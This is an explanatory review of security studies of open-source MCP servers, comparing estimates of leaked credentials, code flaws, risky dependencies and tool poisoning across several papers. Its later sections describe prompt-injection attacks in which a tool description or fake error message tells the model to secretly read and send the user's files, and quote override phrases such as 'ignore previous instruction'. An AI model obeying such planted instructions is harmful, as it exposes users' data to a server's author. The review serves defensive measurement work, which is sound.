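# Security studies of open-source MCP servers

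## What are MCP servers, and how are thousands of them studied at once?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, to outside programs and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connector. Under MCP, a developer writes one connector, called an MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can use it. Anthropic published the first servers, for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other services. By July 2026, developers were downloading the official MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, by the project's own count (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

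Anyone can write an MCP server and publish its code, and thousands of people have. Since 2025 security researchers have collected these servers in bulk and counted how many leak passwords, contain programming errors or carry text meant to mislead the model. Their figures differ widely, partly because the studies selected and examined servers in different ways.

### How a tool call works

The application is the program the user sees. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Inside the application, the MCP client maintains the connection to a server. The server offers tools, which are functions such as reading a file or querying a database. A registry is a public catalogue where developers list their servers for others to find. Independent registries such as Smithery and Glama came first, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened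 an official one in September 2025. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry holds metadata about servers. The code is stored elsewhere, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, traces the messages exchanged when a user asks for the weather in New York. The client first sends the server a request named tools/list. The server replies with an entry for each tool. The weather tool's entry contains its name (get_weather), a note that it expects a city name or zip code, and a tool description, "Get current weather information for a location". The application places these texts in the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the user's question. The model chooses the tool and fills in "New York", and the client sends that choice to the server in a second request,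 tools/call. The server runs its own code and returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, which the model uses to write its answer.

Text by the server's author enters the model's context twice, as a tool description before the call and as a result after it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of servers on the public internet, traces several of MCP's weaknesses to this arrangement, because the model treats the description as trusted text and then acts on it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

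A server's permissions depend on where it runs. A local server is an ordinary program on the user's computer. It runs under the user's identity, as Padilla notes, and can access the user's files and the settings of the application that started it. A local weather server has the same access, though it needs only a network connection. A remote server runs on someone else's machine with that operator's access. The specification leaves authentication optional, and unless the operator adds a login, anyone on the internet can call the server's tools.

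The protocol version of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake between client and server and made each request self-contained, but tools/list and tools/call remain. Most of the servers in the studies predate that change.

### Four kinds of problem

Credential exposure occurs when a developer leaves a key, token or password readable in published code or configuration. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a key for Google's Gemini models in a Python file. Anyone who opens the file can copy the key and run up charges on the owner's account.

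A code flaw is an error in the server's own program that an attacker can exploit. For example, a tool that converts documents might paste the file name it receives into an operating system command. If the file name contains a second command, the server runs that one too. Security researchers call this command injection. They classify it and other flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weakness types.

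A server can also inherit a flaw from a library it loads. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that servers written in Java rely overwhelmingly on one framework, Spring. A flaw in Spring, such as SpringShell, could therefore affect many servers whose developers made no mistake. A scanner can check a server's libraries against Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of disclosed flaws.

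Tool poisoning only affects software that a language model operates. A server's author puts instructions in a tool description to make the model act against the user's interest. For example, a weather tool's description might include instructions to open the user's password file before every call and send its contents as an extra argument, without telling the user. The tool's code can look ordinary because the model carries out the harmful steps.

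### Three ways to examine a server

Static analysis means searching source code for known patterns of error without running it. It is quick. SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, needed between 30 seconds and five minutes for each project that Hasan and colleagues gave it. Static analysis can find keys in files and dangerous commands even in parts of a program that a tester would never trigger. But it doesn't show how a server behaves in use. Padilla points out that operators add their own settings and access controls, and that the version they run may differ from the published one.

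Simple patterns are also poor at detecting how a program uses a piece of data. In *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official registry, Kraishan (2026) checked 42 alerts of each of seven types by hand. Of the alerts about dependencies with no fixed version, 39 were real, but only 7 of those about command injection were, because the pattern could not establish whether a suspicious string ever reached the operating system. A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that are real.

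A second method examines only the tool descriptions. The scanner mcp-scan, from the company Invariant Labs, requests a server's tool list as a client would and searches the text for signs of poisoning. A general code checker would treat the same text as a harmless string. However, mcp-scan does not examine the code. While installing servers to scan, Hasan and colleagues found one for Apple Notes that requires full disk access and one for the game engine Godot that has automatic approval switched on for sensitive operations, and the scanner flagged neither. Using mcp-scan also requires a working installation of each server, often with accounts and access keys for outside services. Kraishan avoided this by extracting 69,027 tool declarations directly from source code, though that approach presumably misses text that a program assembles only when it runs.

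Dynamic analysis means running a server, or contacting a live one, and observing how it behaves. Padilla searched eleven sources for servers on the public internet, confirmed 640 and sent test requests to 414 of them. Such tests can show things that the source code leaves unclear. In one case, a request pointed a server at an internal address of its cloud provider, where an attacker might obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server had tried to fetch the address. However, an outside tester cannot reach servers that run only on users' own computers, or observe code that the requests don't trigger. Public servers also change quickly, and 41.6% of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later.

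Other researchers run their own copies of the servers. For *MCPZoo*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected servers from eight public sources and used an automated agent to build each one, read the error messages when a build failed and try again. They counted a server as runnable only if it started and returned its list of tools. In December 2025, 16,356 of 56,053 distinct servers were runnable. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, which also tested the scanners, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) reported that by July 2026 the collection had grown to 64,611 distinct servers, of which more than 37,288 could run. Missing configuration is a common reason for failure, so the runnable servers probably tend to be simpler to set up.

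### "MCP at First Glance": from 1,899 servers to 73

Hasan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada posted the first version of their mining study, a study of material collected from public code repositories, in June 2025. Most later work cites it. The study also shows how much a collection can shrink between gathering and measurement.

The researchers started from Anthropic's list of servers on GitHub. On 19 March 2025 it contained 88 official servers, which companies had built for their own products, and 255 community servers, for a total of 343. To find more, they searched GitHub for code that imports the official MCP software kits for Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The search returned 1,715 repositories. Of these, 159 were already on Anthropic's list, and the other 1,556 brought the collection to 1,899.

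The search found fewer than half of the 343 servers already known, so it probably also missed many unlisted ones. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss servers built with third-party kits, but they consider the number it found sufficient for the time.

To remove toy projects, they then dropped every repository with fewer than ten stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects that interest them. This left 583 repositories. The filter kept 245 of the 343 listed servers (71%) but only 338 of the 1,556 found by search (22%), so listed servers rose from 18% of the collection to 42%. This shift matters because official servers, which are among the listed ones, were the group in which SonarQube found no vulnerabilities.

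SonarQube checked all 583 servers. Setting up mcp-scan by hand for each one was too laborious, so the researchers drew 83 at random, enough for a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Sixty scans succeeded, and the rest failed because of a fault in the scanner. After its maintainers released a fix, 13 more succeeded, for a total of 73.

The study's best-known percentages therefore come from smaller groups than the full 1,899 servers. General vulnerabilities were found in 42 of 583 servers (7.2%), and suspected tool poisoning in 4 of 73 (5.5%). A ten-point margin of error is wide for a rate as low as 5.5%. The abstract gives both percentages shortly after the figure of 1,899, so a reader could wrongly infer that about 137 and 104 servers were affected. Hasan and colleagues kept that wording when they revised the paper in April 2026, and Kraishan's summary of the earlier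 work also pairs 7.2% with 1,899.

### Other ways to build a population

Guo and colleagues crawled six marketplaces, as some registries call themselves, over 14 days and collected 17,630 entries. After removing inactive forks (copies of other people's projects), placeholders and entries without executable code, they had 8,401 valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were clients. Their introduction gives the number of valid entries as 8,656, but on either figure more than half of the listings were removed. At one marketplace, MCP Market, only 26.4% of 14,280 records were valid. The totals that marketplaces advertise are therefore an unreliable measure of how many working servers exist.

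Kraishan started with all 21,643 servers in the official registry as of August 2026. This required no sampling within the registry, but it left out unregistered servers. About a fifth of the entries named no usable GitHub repository, and another 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Kraishan could scan the code of 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry, and downloaded at most 40 files from each repository.

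| Study | Where the servers came from | Collected | Left to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Anthropic's list and a GitHub search | 1,899 | 583 with SonarQube, 73 with mcp-scan |
| Guo and colleagues | Six marketplaces | 17,630 entries | 8,401 valid projects |
| Kraishan | Official registry | 21,643 | 14,353 with source code |
| Chen and colleagues | MCPZoo collection | 113,927, of which 64,611 unique | More than 37,288 runnable |
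| Padilla | Public internet | 640 confirmed | 414 tested |

Each step from the third column to the fourth can change the reported percentages. Duplicates give extra weight to whatever people copy most. A flawed server that appears in five catalogues counts five times unless someone merges the entries, and merging requires deciding how similar two servers must be to count as one. Wu and colleagues compared the text of configuration and code files, grouped servers that were highly similar and kept one from each group. If a discarded copy contains a fix that the retained copy lacks, the statistics omit that fix. Duplicates can also remain within a single registry. Kraishan's 14,353 servers came from only 13,051 repositories, so one faulty file can count against several servers.

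When a server's link is dead, nobody can tell whether the missing code was safe, so Kraishan left such servers out of the calculation instead of assuming that they were clean. The scanner raised at least one alert for 2,183 servers, which is 15.2% of those scanned but 10.1% of the full registry.

Including toy projects can raise or lower the measured share of servers with flaws. An empty placeholder lowers it because there is no code to contain a flaw, while a weekend experiment may raise it by containing a key that its author never expected a stranger to see. Hasan and colleagues concede that filtering by stars is only a rough remedy. Kraishan found that popular servers were only slightly less likely to have serious alerts and that larger servers were more likely to have them, so a filter that removes mainly small projects could increase the measured share. None of these percentages account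 for how much a server is used, so one with a million users counts the same as one that nobody has installed.

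## How common are leaked credentials, code flaws and risky dependencies?

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers with flawed code range from less than 0.3% to 86%. The studies used different scanners, counted different kinds of flaw and rarely checked by hand how many alerts were real. Estimates based on checked alerts or working attacks fall toward the low end of the range.

### Vulnerabilities in "MCP at First Glance"

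Hasan and colleagues scanned 583 servers with SonarQube, which reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 of them (7.2%). They sorted these into eight patterns. The most common was credential exposure, which affected 3.6% of the servers, or about 21. Lack of access control affected 1.4%, lax rules about which websites may contact a server 1.2%, missing limits on resource use 1.0%, and weak protection of network connections 0.7%. Authentication errors, insecure file creation and poor input validation each appeared in three servers or fewer.

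Language models sorted the vulnerabilities into named patterns. Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 25 and reported perfect agreement with the models. They were checking the pattern names, so their agreement doesn't establish how many of the 277 alerts were flaws that an attacker could use.

The exposed credentials included keys for OpenAI's and Google's models, private keys for Google Cloud service accounts, and GitHub tokens. A GitHub token may give a stranger access to its owner's private repositories or to the systems that build and release the owner's software.

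Only five servers had more than five vulnerabilities each. The other 37 affected servers had at most 185 of the 277 vulnerabilities, so these five had at least 92. All five are larger products, such as Alibaba's Higress, whose developers added MCP to existing functions, and 85% of their vulnerabilities were in YAML files, which hold settings for deploying software. A good part of the total therefore concerns the deployment of larger products and may have little to do with the code that offers tools to a model. Hasan and colleagues also looked at five servers written only for MCP and found that three exposed credentials and two had insecure connections.

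SonarQube found problems in 42 of the 583 servers, but in none of the 61 official ones. This is unlikely to be chance, since if the 42 were spread at random, the probability that none would be official is less than 1%. Size doesn't explain it either, because the official servers had more code than the community ones (a median of 929 lines against 548).

Hasan and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026 and kept the 7.2% figure and the eight patterns in the abstract. The breakdown by pattern here is from the June 2025 version.

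The researchers compare their result with two earlier studies, which found that 46% of Python packages had at least one security issue and that 40% of packages on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript software, depended on code with known vulnerabilities. Neither comparison shows that MCP servers are safer. The npm figure covers flaws in the libraries a package depends on, whereas SonarQube examined the servers' own code. The Python study also used static analysis, but with a different tool and different rules about what counts as an issue.

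The same difficulty affects the claim that only three of the eight patterns overlap with those in traditional software. The lists of common flaws in Python and npm packages came from databases of reported vulnerabilities, not from a scan. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge these differences and think it more likely that their tools missed flaws than that MCP servers are unusually secure.

### Command injection and path traversal

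The eight patterns don't include command injection or path traversal, two well-known flaws. In path traversal, a tool meant to read files in one folder accepts a path that leads outside it.

Command injection and path traversal are prominent among publicly disclosed MCP flaws. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE list for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. They found 119 records, many of them about something else abbreviated "MCP", and kept 24. Seven of the 24 were command injection, five were path traversal and four were other ways to run an attacker's code. Only one was a hardcoded credential, the type of flaw that SonarQube found most often.

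Three of the 24 were critical flaws in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's own server for the version-control program Git. In one, the server passed text from the model's tool call to a Git command without checking it, so an attacker who could influence the model could make the server run other commands. In another, a crafted path could give access to a different repository from the one the user had restricted the server to. Anthropic fixed both in December 2025. Servers from an official source can therefore still have critical flaws, although Hasan and colleagues' official group may not have included this server, because the group consists of companies' integrations with their own products.

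The CVE records cannot show how common each flaw is, because they cover only what people found and chose to report. Someone who finds a leaked key, for example, may ask the owner to cancel it rather than file a report. Only 11 of the 24 flaws were in servers, and the rest were in clients and software development kits. But most of the server flaws were command injection, path traversal or other code execution, so a scan that reports none of these has probably missed some.

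A scanner has to trace a value from the tool's input to the command or file path that uses it to find such a flaw. Only some editions of SonarQube can do this. Hasan and colleagues describe their setup just as Docker-based, so it is unclear whether their scan could have detected these flaws. The 7.2% is best read as the share of servers that one scanner flagged in one configuration.

### Code quality

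SonarQube also found serious code smells in 385 servers (66%) and bugs in 84 (14.4%). The most common smell, in 59.7% of servers, was excessively complex functions, whose many nested conditions and loops make them hard to follow. The most common bugs involved arrays, such as sorting numbers without specifying how to compare them, which in JavaScript puts 10 before 9. The April 2026 abstract gives the same percentages but lists ten bug patterns instead of the original nine. These figures are only indirectly related to security. Complex code takes longer to understand and tends to contain more errors, some of which a reviewer could miss, but a complex function may be safe, and Hasan and colleagues note that SonarQube's "bugs" are not always actual faults. High rates are also normal outside MCP servers, as earlier studies found certain smells in nearly every Python machine-learning project they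 examined.

### Later studies of server code

The highest estimate is from Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*. They examined 222 Python servers with more than 100 GitHub stars and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). They reported 15,962 findings, or about 84 per affected server, compared with fewer than seven in "MCP at First Glance".

The study used CodeQL and Joern, two tools that follow data through a program and could detect flaws that SonarQube may have missed. It found path traversal in 82 servers, but the most widespread weaknesses were missing authorization (154 servers) and missing authentication (129). Whether a server needs these checks depends on how it runs. For example, a local server that communicates only with an application on the same computer may not need its own login.

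Kumar and colleagues had a language model draft 54 search queries for Joern and revised each until it ran without errors. Such queries can still flag harmless code, and the researchers give no precision figure from a manual check. They sent maintainers reports with example attacks but do not say how many findings they confirmed this way. The 86% is therefore the share of popular Python servers with at least one alert, and the share with a real flaw could be much lower.

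They also place about two thirds of the affected servers in a "High" or "Very High" risk band. These bands are relative, because the researchers rescaled the scores so that the riskiest server in the sample received 100 and the least risky 0. The underlying scores come from general ratings of each weakness type and do not reflect what a particular server can reach.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, report 833 vulnerable servers. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries, but dividing 833 by that total would understate the rate, because the 833 come from only four registries, and only from servers whose tools their program could extract. The rate ranged from 1.2% at MCP Store to 4.44% at mcp.so. The four registries had about 31,000 servers with extracted tools, which gives an overall rate of about 2.7%, but that total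 may count some servers more than once because some links led to the same repository.

Li and Gao scanned servers with Semgrep and checked whether its alerts fell within a tool's code. They then inspected 41 of the 377 flagged servers from mcp.so, counting a server as vulnerable if a value supplied to a tool reached a dangerous operation without any check. One charting server, for example, passed the chart specification it received straight to a Python function that runs text as code. Of the 41 servers, 37 were vulnerable, a precision of 90%. Because the sample is small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Even so, the inspection makes the lower rate considerably more trustworthy than the 86%.

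The strictest test for a suspected flaw is to attack a running server. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories and counted a flaw only if such an attack had a visible effect. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. Even if every flaw was in a different repository, less than 0.3% of the repositories scanned had one of these confirmed flaws.

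This is a minimum, because Sun and colleagues looked only for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. They excluded leaked keys, missing logins and flaws that others had already disclosed. In a test on 130 vulnerable servers, their tool missed 10, which they attribute to types of flaw it does not yet cover, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The test also favoured the tool, which had itself discovered 67 of those servers. If all 10 misses were among the other 63, the miss rate there was 16%.

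### How precision changes the figures

Kraishan's census of the official registry shows how far unchecked alerts can mislead. Kraishan used the hand-checked alerts to correct the figure for each type:

corrected share = (servers with an alert ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The most common alert was for unauthenticated exposure, meaning that a server accepts connections from any network, allows any website to contact it, or has its login switched off. The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers (9.57%) for this. Of the 42 alerts checked, 30 (71%) were real. Correcting for false alerts lowers the share of servers affected to about 6.8%.

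| Type of alert | Servers with an alert | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Requests to unchecked addresses | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
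| Passing on a user's credentials | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

The correction barely changes the figure for dependencies but cuts the figure for command injection to about a sixth of its original value. Alerts for command injection were more common than alerts for passing on users' credentials, but after correction command injection is a third as common as passing on credentials.

For all high-severity problems together, the share falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%. This is close to the 7.2% in "MCP at First Glance", but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure because the studies found different mixes of problems. Most of Kraishan's total is unauthenticated exposure, while half of the affected servers in "MCP at First Glance" had exposed credentials.

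The corrected shares also have weaknesses. One person made all the judgments, and the formula removes false alarms without adding back missed problems. To estimate the misses, Kraishan inspected 120 files that had raised no alert and found real problems in two (1.7%). Kraishan treats this rate as small, but the scanner read 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, roughly 4,000 unflagged files would contain a problem, nearly as many as the 4,719 alerts in the census. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest the true shares could be well above the corrected ones.

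Estimates of command injection differ largely because some researchers define it more strictly than others. Guo and colleagues searched 8,060 servers for sensitive functions and found operating system commands in about 1,410, or 17%. Tools often have legitimate reasons to run commands, and the researchers say that such matches do not necessarily mean an attack has taken place. Kraishan searched for patterns suggesting that outside text reaches a command. This flagged 1.06% of servers, and the manual check reduced that to 0.18%.

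Estimates of credential exposure also vary widely, from 3.6% of servers in "MCP at First Glance" to 0.26%, or about 38 servers, in the census after correction. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in what was scanned. For the census, Kraishan ignored published example keys, skipped test and demonstration files, and stopped after 40 files per repository. For "MCP at First Glance", Hasan and colleagues scanned whole projects with at least ten stars, including the large products with many deployment files.

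Neither percentage measures how many keys still worked, but Li and Gao tested this on a small scale. The registry mcp.so lets developers post an example configuration, and some had pasted in their own GitHub tokens. Li and Gao found nine such tokens among 5,659 configurations, and five were still valid in July 2025. They notified the registry and received no reply, but when they collected the configurations again, they found only one token, which had expired. Even one valid token could let an attacker alter the code of every public repository its owner maintains.

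### Risky dependencies

"Risky dependency" can refer to a library version with a known flaw, a library with no fixed version, or a library that many servers share. A figure for one is little help in estimating the others.

A researcher can measure known flaws in dependencies by listing the exact version of every library a server installs, including each library's own dependencies, and checking them against a database of published vulnerabilities. None of the code studies above reports such a count for MCP servers, so they give no reliable estimate of the share affected. The 40% figure for npm is this kind of measure, but it covers JavaScript packages in general. A match doesn't prove that a server is exploitable, because the server might never use the flawed part of the library.

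Some researchers use maintenance as a rough proxy for security, since abandoned projects don't receive fixes. Guo and colleagues report that developers had updated 40.9% of servers within the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The second figure can't be right for MCP servers, because the protocol was less than a year old when they collected the data between July and September 2025. Either the dates are wrong or many of those repositories did not contain MCP servers.

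Unpinned dependencies, which have no fixed version, are easier to detect. Kraishan found them in 425 servers, or 2.96%, and the correction lowers this only to 2.75%. Installing such a server fetches the newest version of the library, which may include security fixes or, if an attacker has taken over the library, malicious code. Pinning a version prevents unexpected changes, but the server may still load a library with a known flaw, and that version can remain vulnerable for years. Kraishan rates unpinned dependencies as a low-severity problem.

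Shared libraries are common. Guo and colleagues give the example of Spring, the framework behind most Java servers, but its reach is limited because only 126 of the 8,060 servers they counted (1.6%) are written in Java. JavaScript accounts for 55.0% and Python for 38.3%, so a flaw in a popular library for either language could spread much further. Sharing can also help, because many Python servers check incoming data with a library called pydantic, and many TypeScript servers with one called zod, so their developers don't have to write those checks themselves.

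The official MCP software kits are another shared dependency. Five of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues collected were in such kits. One, in the TypeScript kit, could let a malicious web page contact an MCP server running on the visitor's computer. A server built on that kit could inherit the flaw, and a scan of the server's own code might not reveal it.

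## How common are tool descriptions with hidden instructions?

In "MCP at First Glance", the scanner mcp-scan flagged 5.5% of servers for suspected tool poisoning, meaning hidden instructions to the model in a tool description. Two much larger searches of published code found suspicious descriptions in fewer than one server in a thousand, and most of those were demonstrations. Some other studies report higher rates, but their counts include more than tool descriptions.

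### The 5.5% in "MCP at First Glance"

The percentage corresponds to 4 of the 73 servers that Hasan and colleagues managed to scan. With so few cases, one server more or less changes the result by over a percentage point. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a percentage from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. That range is equivalent to 13 to 77 of the 583 servers from which the researchers drew their sample.

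The sample is too small to support Hasan and colleagues' claim that tool poisoning is more prevalent than credential exposure. SonarQube found credential exposure in 3.6% of servers, which is well inside the interval for tool poisoning. That interval also leaves out the ten sampled servers whose scans failed. Including them would put the share of poisoned servers between 4.8%, if all ten were clean, and 16.9%, if all ten were poisoned.

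It is also unclear whether the four cases were attacks. Hasan and colleagues call them "potential" tool poisoning in the results section but omit that word from the abstract, even in their April 2026 revision. They don't quote the four descriptions or report that anyone read them to judge their intent.

Because mcp-scan reads only descriptions, it missed the risky permissions of the Apple Notes and Godot servers. Neither case involves a poisoned description, so neither is evidence that the 5.5% estimate is too low.

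### Larger searches of published code

Li and Gao searched tool descriptions from four registries with two filters. One matched phrases modelled on "ignore previous instruction", including synonyms for each of the three words. The other matched tags that draw a model's attention, such as "important" or "attention". They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions: nine at MCP Store, six at mcp.so, two at MCP Market and one at Pulse MCP. They had extracted tools from roughly 31,000 servers, so the rate is about 0.06%.

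Li and Gao then read the 18 descriptions. Most belonged to demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five came from developers who had apparently written clumsy instructions. A tool description in one email server, for example, instructed the model to list the user's messages and then call a second tool, mark_email_as_handled, to remove an email from the inbox. The wrong tool can run if another installed server has a tool with the same name. In Li and Gao's tests, the code editor Cursor always ran the first of two such tools in its list, even when the model had selected the other. They do not report that any of the 18 servers was attacking real users.

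The filters could find only fairly obvious wording. A description containing a polite request for the model to read a private key and pass it on might match neither.

Kraishan searched 69,027 tool declarations from the official registry for four kinds of text: orders to disregard earlier instructions, orders to hide an action from the user, orders to read credential files before acting, and emphasis tags that contain a command. The search excluded defensive wording, such as a warning never to treat certain text as an instruction, and found no matches. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of the 14,353 scanned servers, or about four, could contain overt poisoning.

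That limit is probably too low. Only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories yielded tool declarations, so the patterns had no descriptions to search in the rest. Counting only the 4,238 repositories raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. At Li and Gao's rate, that many repositories would contain two or three suspicious servers on average, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 9%, so the two results are compatible. Kraishan also skipped test and demonstration files, where deliberate examples of poisoning are most likely to be.

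Kraishan's precision figures omit tool poisoning because the detection patterns for it produced no alerts to check. Their accuracy on real cases is therefore unknown, and Kraishan acknowledges that they would miss disguised instructions. The result supports only the conclusion that overt poisoning, the kind used in published demonstrations, is very rare in the official registry.

### Live servers and whole projects

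Padilla flagged 47 of 414 live servers (11.4%) for tool poisoning, but used the term for several different problems. One test searched tool descriptions for known phrases such as "you are now". Another sent the server a fake tool definition inside an ordinary request and checked whether it appeared in the tool list or any later reply, so a server that simply repeats its input could fail. A third requested the tool list twice and raised an alert if the names or input formats had changed without notice. This would also flag harmless updates, and it would miss a change to the description alone.

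The 11.4% is a poor estimate of how many live servers have hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. Padilla does not report how many servers failed each test. The program gave a matching phrase by itself a confidence score below 40 out of 100, and its standard output left out findings below 40. If the 47 come from that output, few or none were flagged for wording alone. Padilla reviewed only findings that scored 70 or more and has not yet published the precision of the individual tests.

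*What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), from Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes an even broader review, in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash examined the code of 17,845 projects. A search for vulnerabilities in general returned too many results to manage. The reviewer then had the model look for signs of deliberate malice, and it marked 1,408 projects (7.9%) as likely malicious.

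The reviewer checked some of these by hand and found that some were demonstrations by security researchers. Others were tiny practice projects without basic protections, which the model had classified as malicious on the grounds that no sensible developer would publish such code. VirusTotal concluded that the model too often classified honest mistakes as malicious. The review covered many kinds of attack, including stolen credentials and malicious updates, and did not separately count hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

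| Study | What counted | Servers or projects flagged | Share | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | A poisoning alert from mcp-scan | 4 of 73 | 5.5% | No check reported |
| Li and Gao | Suspicious phrases or tags in a description | 18 of about 31,000 | 0.06% | Yes |
| Kraishan | Four kinds of overt instruction | 0 of 14,353 | 0% | No alerts to check |
| Padilla | Suspicious text, acceptance of a fake tool, or a changing tool list | 47 of 414 | 11.4% | High-confidence findings only |
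| VirusTotal | Signs of deliberate malice anywhere in the project | 1,408 of 17,845 | 7.9% | Some |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the range is explained by the broad definitions that Padilla and VirusTotal use. The 5.5% from mcp-scan still conflicts with the rates below 0.1% from the two searches of published code. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because even the bottom of the mcp-scan interval is more than thirty times Li and Gao's rate.

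More likely, the scanners differ in what they treat as suspicious. Tool descriptions tell a model what to do, so harmless ones often contain commands. A database server might tell the model to call a certain tool first, because the model needs the table names before it can write a query. The same words in a weather tool could divert unrelated requests to the tool's author. A text search has difficulty separating the two because they differ only in purpose. Kraishan's patterns match only blatant instructions, which avoids most such false alarms but misses subtler attacks. Without the text of the four descriptions that mcp-scan flagged, nobody can tell whether they were subtle attacks or ordinary commands.

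The samples also differ. Hasan and colleagues scanned servers with at least ten GitHub stars in early 2025, Li and Gao included obscure projects from four registries, and Kraishan examined the official registry more than a year later. Popular servers may have longer descriptions with more instructions for the model, which would give a scanner more to flag, but none of the studies tested this.

The source of the descriptions also matters. Padilla and mcp-scan obtained them from running servers. Kraishan, like Li and Gao, extracted them from code, which can miss some of the text. For example, Li and Gao acknowledge that their program misses tools that a server creates in a loop.

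A server with clean descriptions could still send hidden instructions later, in the result of a tool call, where searches of descriptions cannot find them. Li and Gao tested both methods on ten combinations of an application and a model, with five attempts for each. When they tried to misuse the application's own tools, such as its file reader, instructions in a description succeeded in 42 of 50 attempts, and instructions in a false error message from the server succeeded in 48. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond differently.

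### Changes after installation

Nearly all of these results describe a server at a single moment. Its author could provide a harmless description when people install it and a poisoned one later, which security researchers call a rug pull. The new text may arrive without the user doing anything. The applications that Li and Gao tested fetched the current descriptions when they restarted, and none checked the new text. A common way of starting a server also downloads its latest version each time.

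The new text may not come from the original author. GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Li and Gao found 212 registry entries with dead links that an attacker could take over this way, and another 304 that still pointed to the old name of a renamed account. Attackers could exploit both kinds of entry, but Li and Gao do not report that anyone had done so.

Kraishan measured how often servers change by comparing successive versions in the official registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their registry description, software packages or network address. Silent drift, in which the description or destination changes but the name and identifiers stay the same, affected 40.6%. Most of this drift was in the registry description, which 36.4% of the servers had changed.

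The 51.1% figure excludes servers with only one version, which make up more than half of the registry. Of all 21,643 servers, 4,547 (21%) changed. At least half of those changed within a day of their first publication, which could simply mean that developers were correcting a new listing.

The most worrying type of change is a move to another host, because the client then sends its requests, and any data in them, to a different machine. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) that had changed hosts while keeping the same name. The protocol does not notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company, but the registry contains nothing to distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

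Servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a high-severity alert in their code. Kraishan suggests that less careful development may cause both the drift and the alerts. The association is not evidence that the changes were malicious.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) analyzed 120 snapshots of the official registry, covering 19,099 servers over 89 days between April and July 2026. On average, 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days and about 19% within 89 days, although Bharti treats the second figure as a rough trend because it is based on the small early registry. The description text changed in 3.3% of entries within 30 days and 6.9% within 89 days.

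Among servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. Because the same servers kept changing, the share that changed at least once over 89 days was much lower than the 73% this daily rate would suggest. New servers changed most often, so scans of them go out of date fastest.

Neither Kraishan nor Bharti measured changes in tool descriptions. The official registry does not record tool definitions, and its description of a server is a summary of at most 100 characters. A developer can edit the summary and the tool descriptions independently, so poisoning a tool description need not change the summary. The drift figures show how often listings change, which may be much more or less often than the text given to models changes.

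*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents cope with changing servers, also compares the tools in the first and latest versions of those servers. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. For servers published through npm, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. Such changes are normal in software development, and their frequency makes a malicious edit harder to notice.

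Version numbers don't reveal every change either. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 live servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to respond differently, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. A response can change because of new data or a repair, not only because of an attack.

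## What do the studies recommend, and how well does it work?

The studies recommend scanning servers, limiting their access, requiring a login and watching for changes. Researchers have tested scanning the most, and found that scanners raise many false alarms and miss many attacks. Limiting each server's permissions did better in a small test, but it cannot stop an attack that needs only the access a server already has.

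### The advice in "MCP at First Glance"

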